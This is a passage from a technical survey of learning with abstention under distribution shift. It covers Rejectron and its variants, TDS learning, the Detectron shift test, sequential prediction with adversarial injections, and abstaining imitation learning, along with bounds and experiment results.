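PQ learning assumes that Q does not depend on the training sample. Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse Rejectron against a stronger adversary, in four steps:

1. The learner fits h to the training data.
2. Nature draws a true test set of n inputs from P.
3. The adversary, who knows the training data, the target, h, the true test set and the learner's algorithm, replaces as many of these inputs as it likes with any others.
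4. The learner sees the altered test set, without labels, and chooses S.

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron's error on the altered test set and the share of the true test set that it rejects are both at most

√((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

For d = 10 and δ = 5%, this bound is 17% at n = 10,000 and 2.0% at n = 1,000,000. Although the adversary is stronger, the bound is smaller than those for PQ learning because it applies only to the given test set, not to future inputs from Q.

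The earlier proof needs almost no change. The error bound already holds for every possible test set. The bound on rejections covers every region that h and T other classifiers could produce, including the one that results from the adversary's choice of test inputs. The true test set and the training set are both draws from P, so they are exchangeable.

The guarantee also limits false rejections, meaning inputs that the adversary did not change but Rejectron rejected. They make up at most 17% of the test set in the first case. If the adversary replaces 30% of the inputs, Rejectron rejects at most 47% of the altered set.

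The guarantee requires the learner to select S after the adversary has chosen the test set. In the published reviews of the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, one reviewer objected that an adversary who can see h would presumably also see S and choose test inputs from within it, leading to an arms race. The theorem resolves part of this objection. Rejectron is deterministic, so the adversary can work out in advance which S any test set will produce, and the guarantee still holds. But if the learner keeps S fixed, the adversary can look for a single mistake inside S and repeat it in a new batch, so the learner has to select S again for each batch.

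The guarantees also hold when an attacker adds correctly labelled examples to the training set, the kind of attack that defeats the one-inclusion method. The bounds in terms of n stay the same as long as the training set still contains the n original draws from P and the weight on the training data exceeds the total number of training examples, including the additions.

### Choosing what to reject without labels

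A second algorithm, URejectron, chooses S from unlabelled inputs alone. It looks for two classifiers in C that agree on all training inputs but disagree on more than a fraction ε of the accepted test inputs, whereas Rejectron compares candidates with h. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree and repeats. If h is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the accepted test inputs, then h and the target are such a pair, so the error bound follows as before. URejectron has the same guarantee as Rejectron against an adversary who sees h.

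Because URejectron ignores the labels, it works with any consistent classifier trained separately and also suits problems with more than two labels. But each step has to search over pairs of classifiers, which requires a more powerful form of ERM. URejectron may also reject inputs whose labels the training data determine. For example, suppose the classifiers are thresholds that label small numbers positive, and 0.3 and 0.4 are neighbouring training inputs, both positive. Every consistent threshold labels 0.35 positive, so Rejectron accepts it. URejectron ignores the labels, so it also considers thresholds with cut-offs just above 0.3 and just below 0.4. These two agree on all training inputs, so URejectron rejects the region between them if enough test inputs fall there.

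It would be simpler to train a classifier from C to tell training inputs from test inputs and reject whatever clearly belongs to the test set, but this does not work for every class. For example, if C consists of halfspaces, no single one can separate a suspiciously dense cluster of test inputs from training data that surrounds it. Two halfspaces with nearly parallel boundaries, one on either side of the cluster, can still classify it differently.

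### The experiments with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the simple idea in two experiments on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. Their training set contained 7,000 images of each of the eight lower-case letters a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t, or 56,000 in total. They reserved another 3,000 images of each letter for testing, and these made up half of each 48,000-image test set.

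In the adversarial experiment, an adversary imitating a spammer produced the other half. For each letter, it took the first reserved image that the classifier h got wrong and made 3,000 copies, changing one pixel in each by at most 4 steps on a scale of 256. In the natural experiment, the other half consisted of upper-case versions of the same letters, which h had not been trained on but was supposed to give the same labels.

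The researchers used a one-round version of URejectron. They trained one model to distinguish training images from test images and rejected every image that it scored as sufficiently typical of the test set. They tried both a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a small neural network. When classifying ordinary lower-case letters, the random forest had an error rate of 3.6% and the neural network had an error rate of 1.3%. The researchers varied the cut-off for rejection and plotted the rejection rate under P against the error rate among accepted test images. In each experiment, some cut-offs kept both rates low.

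For comparison, they trained SelectiveNet, a neural network that has a built-in reject option and learns from P alone. They set it to accept about 70% of inputs.

| Images | SelectiveNet rejects | SelectiveNet's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lower-case letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Half lower-case, half upper-case | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Half lower-case, half repeated mistakes | 24.04% | 76.78% |

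SelectiveNet thus handled the capitals well without access to any test images in advance. It failed against the repeated mistakes because its rule for accepting images was fixed before they arrived. The 76.78% figure is puzzling, however. The altered images make up half of the test set, so even if SelectiveNet had accepted and mislabelled all of them, they would be only about 66% of the images it accepted. The figure may refer to some part of the test set.

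The experiments are weak evidence for Rejectron itself. The reviewer who raised the arms race pointed out that the researchers had tested only a much simplified version, which the reviewer would have considered a baseline for the full algorithm. The reviewer also thought the adversarial test set was too easy, since thousands of near-copies of a few images are simple to detect, and suggested blending pairs of misclassified images instead. Goldwasser and colleagues present the experiments as a proof of concept. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) names Rejectron as the primary motivation for its practical method of detecting harmful changes in the test data.

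### Conditions and costs

All the guarantees for the realizable case assume that the labelling rule stays the same between training and test. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for detecting illegal images, because under US law the legality of such an image depends only on its content. If the law changes between training and test, the labelling rule changes too, and the guarantees no longer apply.

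The learner also needs a large batch of test inputs before it can decide what to reject. This suits systems that classify messages or scans in bulk. When answers are needed immediately, the method can still be useful afterward. For example, a platform could run it once a day and send the rejected images to human inspectors, and a hospital could discover that a group of unusual scans points to a new disease.

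Even when the theorem holds, the learner may reject most test inputs. Another reviewer raised this as the main practical weakness. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, added a fixed penalty to the loss for each test input on which the learner abstains. Their bound on the total loss matches the standard one when P = Q. Otherwise, it increases by the penalty multiplied by the total variation distance between P and Q.

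Heavy rejection can also be unfair. Commercial programs that classify gender from photographs have been highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because their developers trained them on light-skinned ones. A selective classifier might refuse to classify many dark-skinned faces. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning in such cases and recommend collecting more diverse data, or not using machine learning at all.

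Rejectron makes few calls to ERM, but each call may take a lot of computation. When some halfspace fits all the data, finding one is easy, for instance by linear programming. But the artificial data set in Rejectron's second step gives the test inputs labels that contradict h, and usually no classifier in C fits all of it. ERM then requires finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes, which is computationally hard in general. Later work looked for ways to do the same task with less computation.

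## 2021 to 2026: cheaper algorithms, rejected test sets and sequences

Much of the work after 2020 was on achieving PQ learning's guarantee without Rejectron's computationally demanding calls to ERM. Other researchers changed the problem by letting the learner refuse a whole test set or by presenting the test inputs one at a time.

### Noise on one side only

Kalai and Kanade proved in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that PQ learning needs only a reliable learner, meaning one that can handle one-sided noise. Such a learner must almost never label a negative example positive, and it must find nearly as many positive examples as the best classifier in C that never makes this mistake.

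Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, works as follows:

1. Fit a classifier c to the training data, and slice the inputs into those that c labels negative and those that it labels positive.
2. In the negative slice, build an artificial data set. Half of it consists of training examples with their true labels, and the other half of test inputs, all labelled positive.
3. Run the reliable learner on this data set, and reject every input in the slice that the resulting classifier labels positive.
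4. Repeat with the test inputs that are left. Stop when a round catches less than a fraction ε/2 of them, or when the slice holds at most a fraction ε of Q.
5. Treat the positive slice in the same way, with the two labels exchanged.

Slice-and-Dice rejects an entire slice if its probability under P is below ε. In the running example, a classifier with ten wrong marks has a positive slice of probability 0.5%. For any ε above that, the algorithm abstains on all ten marks, so an adversary gains nothing by repeating them.

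The target f limits the errors in the negative slice. Since f labels every training example correctly, and all the artificial labels on test inputs are positive, f never labels a negative example positive. The reliable learner must therefore catch nearly as many of the remaining test inputs as f labels positive. If a round catches less than ε/2 of them, f can label at most about ε of them positive. These are the only inputs in the slice that c gets wrong.

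Each round removes at least a fraction ε/2 of the remaining test inputs, so there are at most M = (2/ε) ln(1/ε) rounds. With ε = 10%, M is about 46. The algorithm runs the reliable learner to an accuracy of ε/(2M), or 0.11%, so that the rejections under P over all rounds add up to at most ε plus the error rate of c.

The slicing is necessary. Suppose C consists of halfspaces through the origin in the plane, P is uniform on two opposite points u and −u, and Q also includes another opposite pair, v and −v. The training labels do not determine the labels of v and −v, so the learner should reject both. But every such halfspace gives opposite points opposite labels, so none can separate the pair v, −v from the pair u, −u. Each slice contains only one point from each pair, and a halfspace can separate those two points.

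The equivalence also holds in the other direction, since a PQ learner can be used to solve a problem with one-sided noise. The learner receives the negative examples as training data and the positive ones, without their labels, as test inputs. The resulting classifier labels positive everything that the PQ learner rejects or labels positive. It labels few negative examples positive, because the PQ learner rejects little of P.

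Slice-and-Dice changes the computation but not the √(d/n) rate. Kalai and Kanade did not study the trade-off between errors and rejections. At the accuracy their algorithm needs, standard agnostic bounds would require order d/ε⁴ examples, up to logarithms, while Rejectron needs d/ε².

How much computation this saves depends on the class. For parities, a learner can reject every input that is not a sum, modulo 2, of training inputs. The training labels determine the label of every input it accepts, so it makes no errors under any Q. Among n + 1 inputs with k features, at most k lie outside the span of the rest, so by exchangeability the learner rejects at most a fraction k/(n + 1) of P on average. Parities therefore keep the d/n rate. Learning parities from noisy labels, by contrast, is so hard that several cryptographic systems depend on its difficulty.

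Conjunctions, by contrast, are easy to learn when P = Q, but an efficient PQ learner for them would yield an efficient PAC learner for DNF formulas, which are ORs of conjunctions. If a formula has s conjunctions, at least one of them covers at least 1/s of the positive examples and none of the negative ones. A reliable learner would therefore find a classifier slightly better than guessing, which boosting would turn into an accurate one. Whether DNF formulas are efficiently learnable has been an open question since Valiant's 1984 paper.

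### Refusing the whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proposed a coarser form of abstention in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023). The learner has the same data as in PQ learning, but it either accepts the whole test set or refuses it. With probability at least 1 − δ, two things must hold:

- If the learner accepts, its classifier has an error rate of at most ε under Q.
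- If P = Q, the learner accepts.

Researchers call this model TDS learning for short. Its guarantee is weaker than PQ learning's. Suppose 1% of the test inputs come from a new source. A TDS learner may reject the whole test set, while a PQ learner can reject at most about 1% + ε of the inputs. Any PQ learner can also be turned into a TDS learner that accepts the test set if the PQ learner rejects at most about 2ε of it. The error is then at most 3ε, even if every rejected input would have been misclassified.

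Rejecting the whole test set has one advantage when no classifier in C is perfect. Let λ again be the lowest sum of training and test error of any classifier in C. For a PQ learner, a total of errors and rejections of order √λ may be unavoidable. A TDS learner can reach an error of order λ for some classes and training distributions, and *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* proves that no TDS learner can guarantee less.

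The first TDS algorithms compared averages. For inputs with k coordinates, the learner computes the average over the test set of each coordinate, each product of two coordinates, and so on up to some degree ℓ, and accepts if these averages match those under P. This test is informative if C has sandwiching polynomials, meaning that every f in C lies between two polynomials of degree ℓ whose average gap under P is small. If the averages match, the average gap is also small on the test set, so the polynomials closely approximate f there, even though the learner has seen no test labels.

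The running time grows like k^ℓ, so the algorithm is fast only when ℓ is small. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) describes the best case as TDS learning that takes no longer than ordinary PAC learning. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proved that TDS learning is strictly harder than PAC learning for monotone functions under a uniform P and for convex sets under a normal P.

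### Tolerating a few strange inputs

Matching averages is a fragile test because a few extreme inputs can make it fail. Suppose P is the standard normal distribution on the line, and someone moves 0.1% of the test inputs to 100. The average of x² rises from 1 to about 11, so the learner rejects the whole set.

In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel and colleagues replaced the comparison. They require only that, for every polynomial p of degree ℓ, the average of p(x)² on the accepted test inputs not be too far above its average under P. If some p violates this, p(x)² must be very large on part of the test set. The algorithm finds a cut-off for p(x)² above which nearly all test inputs were not drawn from P, rejects every input above it and looks for the next violation. In the example, it could reject all inputs beyond 10, which removes the inputs at 100 and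 almost none of those drawn from P.

Their theorem has a parameter α between 0 and 1. With high probability, for every p of degree at most ℓ,

average of p² over accepted inputs from Q ≤ (200/α) · average of p² under P,

where rejected inputs count as zero, and the rejected share of P is at most α · TV(P, Q) + ε/2. The first bound applies directly to the gap between two sandwiching polynomials, because that gap is itself a polynomial. The average squared gap therefore has to be small under P, a stronger condition than a small average gap.

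The theorem assumes that polynomials rarely take extreme values under P, which holds for the normal distribution, the uniform distribution on yes/no features and all isotropic log-concave distributions. It assumes nothing about Q. For halfspaces under a normal P, with a target in C, the running time is k^(O(log(1/ε))), whereas all earlier PQ algorithms took time exponential in a power of k. If no halfspace is perfect, the exponent rises to about 1/ε⁴ for PQ learning and 1/ε² for TDS learning. At ε = 10%, those exponents are 10,000 and 100 before constants, so the running time grows polynomially rather than exponentially in k, but the algorithms are still too slow to use.

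The same filter lets a TDS learner accept test sets whose total variation distance from P is of order ε. The statistical trade-off is unchanged, since halving α still halves the rejections and doubles the factor by which errors may grow.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (May 2026) removed the need for a small squared gap. The algorithm first fits a classifier h to the training data by polynomial regression. It then takes the test inputs that h labels positive and looks for a polynomial p whose average over the test set, with p set to zero on all other inputs, greatly exceeds the corresponding average of |p| under P. If it finds one, it rejects the inputs labelled positive on which |p| is large. It repeats this for the inputs labelled negative. Splitting the inputs by predicted label resembles the slices of Kalai and Kanade.

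The filter limits how far the test averages may exceed the training averages, but does not require them to match. Matching would be impossible even in harmless cases. If P is uniform between −1 and 1, Q is uniform between 0 and 1, and h labels positive numbers positive, then h labels half of P and all of Q positive. A learner that rejects little of P must accept nearly all of Q, so the two shares cannot match.

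For a target in C, the theorem guarantees an error of at most ε under Q and a rejection rate of at most η under P. The running time and the number of examples are polynomial in k^ℓ, 1/ε and 1/η, apart from the confidence term. The degree ℓ must be high enough for the average gap under P to be of order εη, because errors may be 1/η times as frequent on accepted test inputs as on training inputs. The trade-off behind √(d/n) therefore remains. Polynomials must again not take extreme values too often under P, a condition that all log-concave distributions satisfy.

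The method needs much less computation for some classes. For DNF formulas with s terms under a uniform P, the exponent of k falls from about √s to order (log s)². Ignoring constants, √s is 1,000 and (ln s)² is about 191 for a million terms. For functions of a fixed number of halfspaces under log-concave distributions, the method runs in polynomial time at any constant error and rejection rate, and no earlier PQ algorithm had a proven running time.

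### Why refusing a test set is as hard as refusing inputs

These algorithms all need a well-behaved P. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (May 2026) showed that any efficient TDS learner that works for every P and Q can be converted into an efficient PQ learner for the same class. So although TDS learning guarantees less than PQ learning, it can efficiently do without the assumption on P only if PQ learning can too.

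If the TDS learner accepts, its classifier already does what PQ learning requires, without rejecting any inputs. If it refuses the m test inputs, it would still have accepted m inputs from P in their place. Replacing those inputs one at a time with inputs from Q lowers the probability of acceptance from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so at least one of the m replacements lowers it by about 1/m. Putting a new input in that position and checking whether the learner accepts gives a weak test of whether the input came from P or Q.

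The next step is to strengthen this test. Ordinary boosting would reweight the two distributions and run the learner again. If the learner then accepted, its classifier would be accurate for the reweighted test distribution, which may say little about Q. The reduction instead divides the inputs into regions, and continues until nearly every region is of one of these kinds:

- The TDS learner accepts P and Q restricted to the region, so its classifier is accurate on that part of Q.
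- P gives the region at most ε times as much probability as Q does. The PQ learner rejects it.
- Q gives the region at most ε times as much probability as P does. Any label will do.

Adding up over the regions, the learner rejects at most about ε of P and makes errors on at most about 2ε of Q.

The reduction improves neither the rate nor the running time. Its main use is to transfer hardness. It shows that, without assumptions on P, TDS learning of halfspaces is as hard as PQ learning, even if no input lies close to the boundary. The learner can avoid this hardness if it may ask for the labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the test set. It can then estimate the direction of the boundary accurately and abstain on inputs too close to the boundary. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* shows that this makes halfspaces efficiently PQ-learnable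 for every P and Q.

### Detecting a harmful shift from ten inputs

A user with a trained classifier may only want to know whether it is safe to use on a new batch of inputs. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* adapts Rejectron into a test for this, called the Detectron. It trains up to five new classifiers that agree with the user's classifier on the training data and disagree with it as much as possible on the batch. The Detectron gives each input in a batch of size m a weight of 1/(m + 1), instead of copying every training input many times as Rejectron does.

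The classifiers disagree somewhat even without a shift, so the test repeats the procedure on 100 fresh batches from P and raises an alarm if the batch being tested produces more disagreement than 95% of them. A second version instead compares how uncertain the classifiers' combined predictions are, and usually does better.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan tried their test on three datasets. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set collected to replicate the CIFAR-10 test set, Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from several hospitals, and the UCI heart disease data contain patient records from several countries. They drew 100 batches of each size and measured how often each method raised an alarm. The table gives the rate for the uncertainty version of their test and, in brackets, for the best of seven other methods.

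| Data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 35% (33%) | 56% (52%) | 92% (74%) |
| Camelyon17 | 97% (42%) | 100% (62%) | 100% (89%) |
| UCI heart disease | 45% (15%) | 88% (51%) | 100% (98%) |

The standard errors are up to five percentage points, so the lead on CIFAR-10.1 at 10 and 20 inputs could be due to chance. The leads on the medical data at those sizes are far too large to be due to chance. These experiments test Rejectron's central idea on natural shifts and modern classifiers, which the 2020 letter experiments hardly did.

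The test gives no bound on the error, whether or not it detects a shift. With ten images from CIFAR-10.1, it misses the shift about two times in three. It can also miss a harmful shift if the model class is too simple to contain classifiers that disagree on the new inputs.

### Foreign inputs in a random stream

PQ learning requires a clean training set and a whole batch of test inputs. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) drops both requirements. In each of T rounds, the input is either drawn at random from P or injected by an adversary, who may choose any input. The learner predicts or abstains and then sees the correct label, but it never finds out which inputs were injected. Mistakes count in every round, but abstentions count only when the input was drawn from P.

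If P is known, the learner can do almost as well as on a purely random stream. The 2023 algorithm has a total error of order d² log T. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improved this to order d log T by using a single measure of the learner's remaining uncertainty.

Thresholds show how the measure works. Let P be uniform between 0 and 1, and let g be the length of the gap that may still contain the cut-off. The measure is

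Θ = 1 + βg,

where β is a number that the learner chooses. For an input inside the gap, the learner computes what Θ would become under each of the two possible labels. If both values exceed three quarters of Θ, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that leaves the larger value, so that every mistake lowers Θ by at least a quarter. Θ starts at 1 + β and never falls below 1, which limits the number of mistakes to ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3). A little algebra shows that the learner abstains only when g is below 1/β, and a clean input then lands in the gap with probability below 1/β.

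With β = T = 10,000, the learner makes at most 32 mistakes and, on average, abstains on at most one clean input. The binary search that forced 5,000 mistakes on a learner without abstention can force at most 32 on this one, because this learner can abstain on injected inputs without penalty.

For a general class, the measure adds up β^j times the probability that the remaining classifiers shatter j random inputs from P, for j from 0 to d. The guarantee becomes

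mistakes ≤ d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3), expected abstentions on clean inputs ≤ 2T/β,

even if the adversary reacts to everything that has happened so far. For d = 10 and β = T = 10,000, that is at most 320 mistakes and two abstentions. Per round, the error is of order d log T/T, so here the d/n rate returns, up to a logarithm. In PQ learning, even full knowledge of P and Q does not achieve this. The difference is that the sequential learner sees the correct label after each round: in the 2020 lower-bound construction, it could predict "negative" for every new input and would make at most d mistakes in total.

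### The square root returns when P is unknown

Goel and colleagues also gave an algorithm that doesn't need to know P for classes with d = 1, where its total error is of order √(T log T), and a similar one for rectangles. Heinzler's master's thesis, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), corrected inaccuracies in their arguments and extended the approach to thresholds with noisy labels.

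Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that the square root is unavoidable even for d = 1. Their inputs are the nodes of a tree, and each classifier labels as positive the nodes on one path from the root. For T = 10,000, the rounds form 100 blocks of 100. In each block, the learner sees random draws from 100 children of a node on the hidden path, and exactly one of those children is positive. Only one block, chosen at random, consists of clean inputs, and the learner cannot tell which one from the data.

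A learner that always abstains is penalized for all 100 rounds of the clean block. One that predicts "negative" until it has seen the positive child makes a mistake in about 63 blocks. Mixing the two does not help much, because each abstention adds 1/100 to the total penalty on average and each risky prediction adds about the same. Labels from one block do not help in the next, where the path continues to a new set of children.

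Blanchard and colleagues found the exact rate for every d against an adversary who fixes all injections in advance. The total error is of order

√(dT), or √(d/T) per round,

and for some classes no learner does better by more than a constant factor. An earlier algorithm by Yu and Blanchard had needed order T^(3/4). With d = 10 and a million rounds, the new theorem allows at most 21,500 mistakes, or 2.2% of rounds. Its bound on abstentions has an unspecified constant.

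Since the learner can't compute probabilities under P, the new algorithm counts shattered subsets of the inputs seen so far. The proof is another leave-one-out argument. In any history, at most order d/β of the inputs would make the learner abstain if they came last. The clean inputs are exchangeable with each other, so the learner abstains on the i-th of them with probability at most order d/(βi). Summing over i gives a factor of log T, which the algorithm avoids by giving older inputs more weight. The adversary may also choose the clean inputs, as long as they arrive in random order.

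Less is known about an adversary who reacts to the learner. For halfspaces in p coordinates, the bounds of Blanchard and colleagues contain a term of order p⁵(log T)⁵, where T is the number of rounds. With p = 2 and a million rounds, this term is about 16 million before constants, which is more than the number of rounds.

### Adversaries who cannot aim precisely

Another way to weaken Littlestone's adversary, without abstention, is to make it choose a distribution instead of a single input in each round. The density of that distribution may be at most Λ times that of a fixed distribution, such as the uniform one. Goel and colleagues describe such smoothed adversaries as a mild restriction, similar to adding a little noise to each input.

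For thresholds, the cap prevents binary search from forcing a mistake in every round. Suppose the learner predicts as if the cut-off were at the midpoint of the gap that may still contain it. Every mistake at least halves the gap, and an input lands in a gap of length g with probability at most Λg. After log₂(ΛT) mistakes, the gap is at most 1/(ΛT) long, so the learner makes at most one more mistake on average over the remaining rounds. With Λ = 200 and T = 10,000, the expected total is at most 22.

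Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty proved the general result in work from 2020 onwards. Against capped adversaries, the VC dimension again determines how well a learner can do, and the bound depends on Λ only through its logarithm. The bound for a fixed Q multiplied the error by Λ. The sequential learner does better because it sees the labels of the inputs that the adversary favours.

### Imitating an expert in a changed environment

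*Learning When to Stop* (Goel and colleagues, May 2026) extended PQ learning to programs that act. The learner has recordings of an expert in a training environment, such as a driver on dry roads, which show both the situations and the expert's actions. Its recordings from the test environment show only the situations. It must return a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a rule for when to stop. The policy should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the test environment it should do nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

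Treating each of the H steps of a run as a separate PQ problem multiplies the number of recordings needed by H². The errors of all the steps add up, so each step needs a tolerance H times smaller, and the number of examples grows with the inverse square of the tolerance. For runs of 100 steps, the learner needs 10,000 times as many recordings.

The algorithm of Goel and colleagues, SeqRejectron, avoids this factor by judging whole runs. It follows one policy that fits the training recordings and compares it with a small set of others that also fit, called validators. At the first situation where any validator would act differently, it stops. For deterministic policies from a finite set Π, with a bounded total cost per run, it needs

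order log|Π|/ε² recordings,

up to logarithms, however long the runs are. Here log|Π| plays the part of d, so the rate is again the square root from PQ learning. With a million policies and ε = 10%, the formula gives about 1,400 recordings before constants, compared with 14 million for the separate treatment of 100 steps.

A small set of validators is enough because of exchangeability. If the expert's policy and K validators were all drawn at random from the same distribution over policies, then on any run the expert's policy would have at most a 1/(K + 1) chance of being the first of the K + 1 to depart from the learner's. The expert's policy is not random, but the minimax theorem from game theory shows that validators can be drawn in a way that gives the same bound for every policy in Π. With 100 validators, the learner's policy fails to stop in time on at most about 1% of runs.

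The rate changes if the expert acts partly at random. Two random policies can differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing, so the algorithm adds up the differences along the run and stops when the sum exceeds a budget. Goel and colleagues prove that any learner then needs at least order 1/ε³ labelled examples, even for runs of a single step. With a million examples, 1/ε³ corresponds to an ε of 1%, while 1/ε² would give 0.1%. One part of their upper bound matches this limit, but another may be too large.
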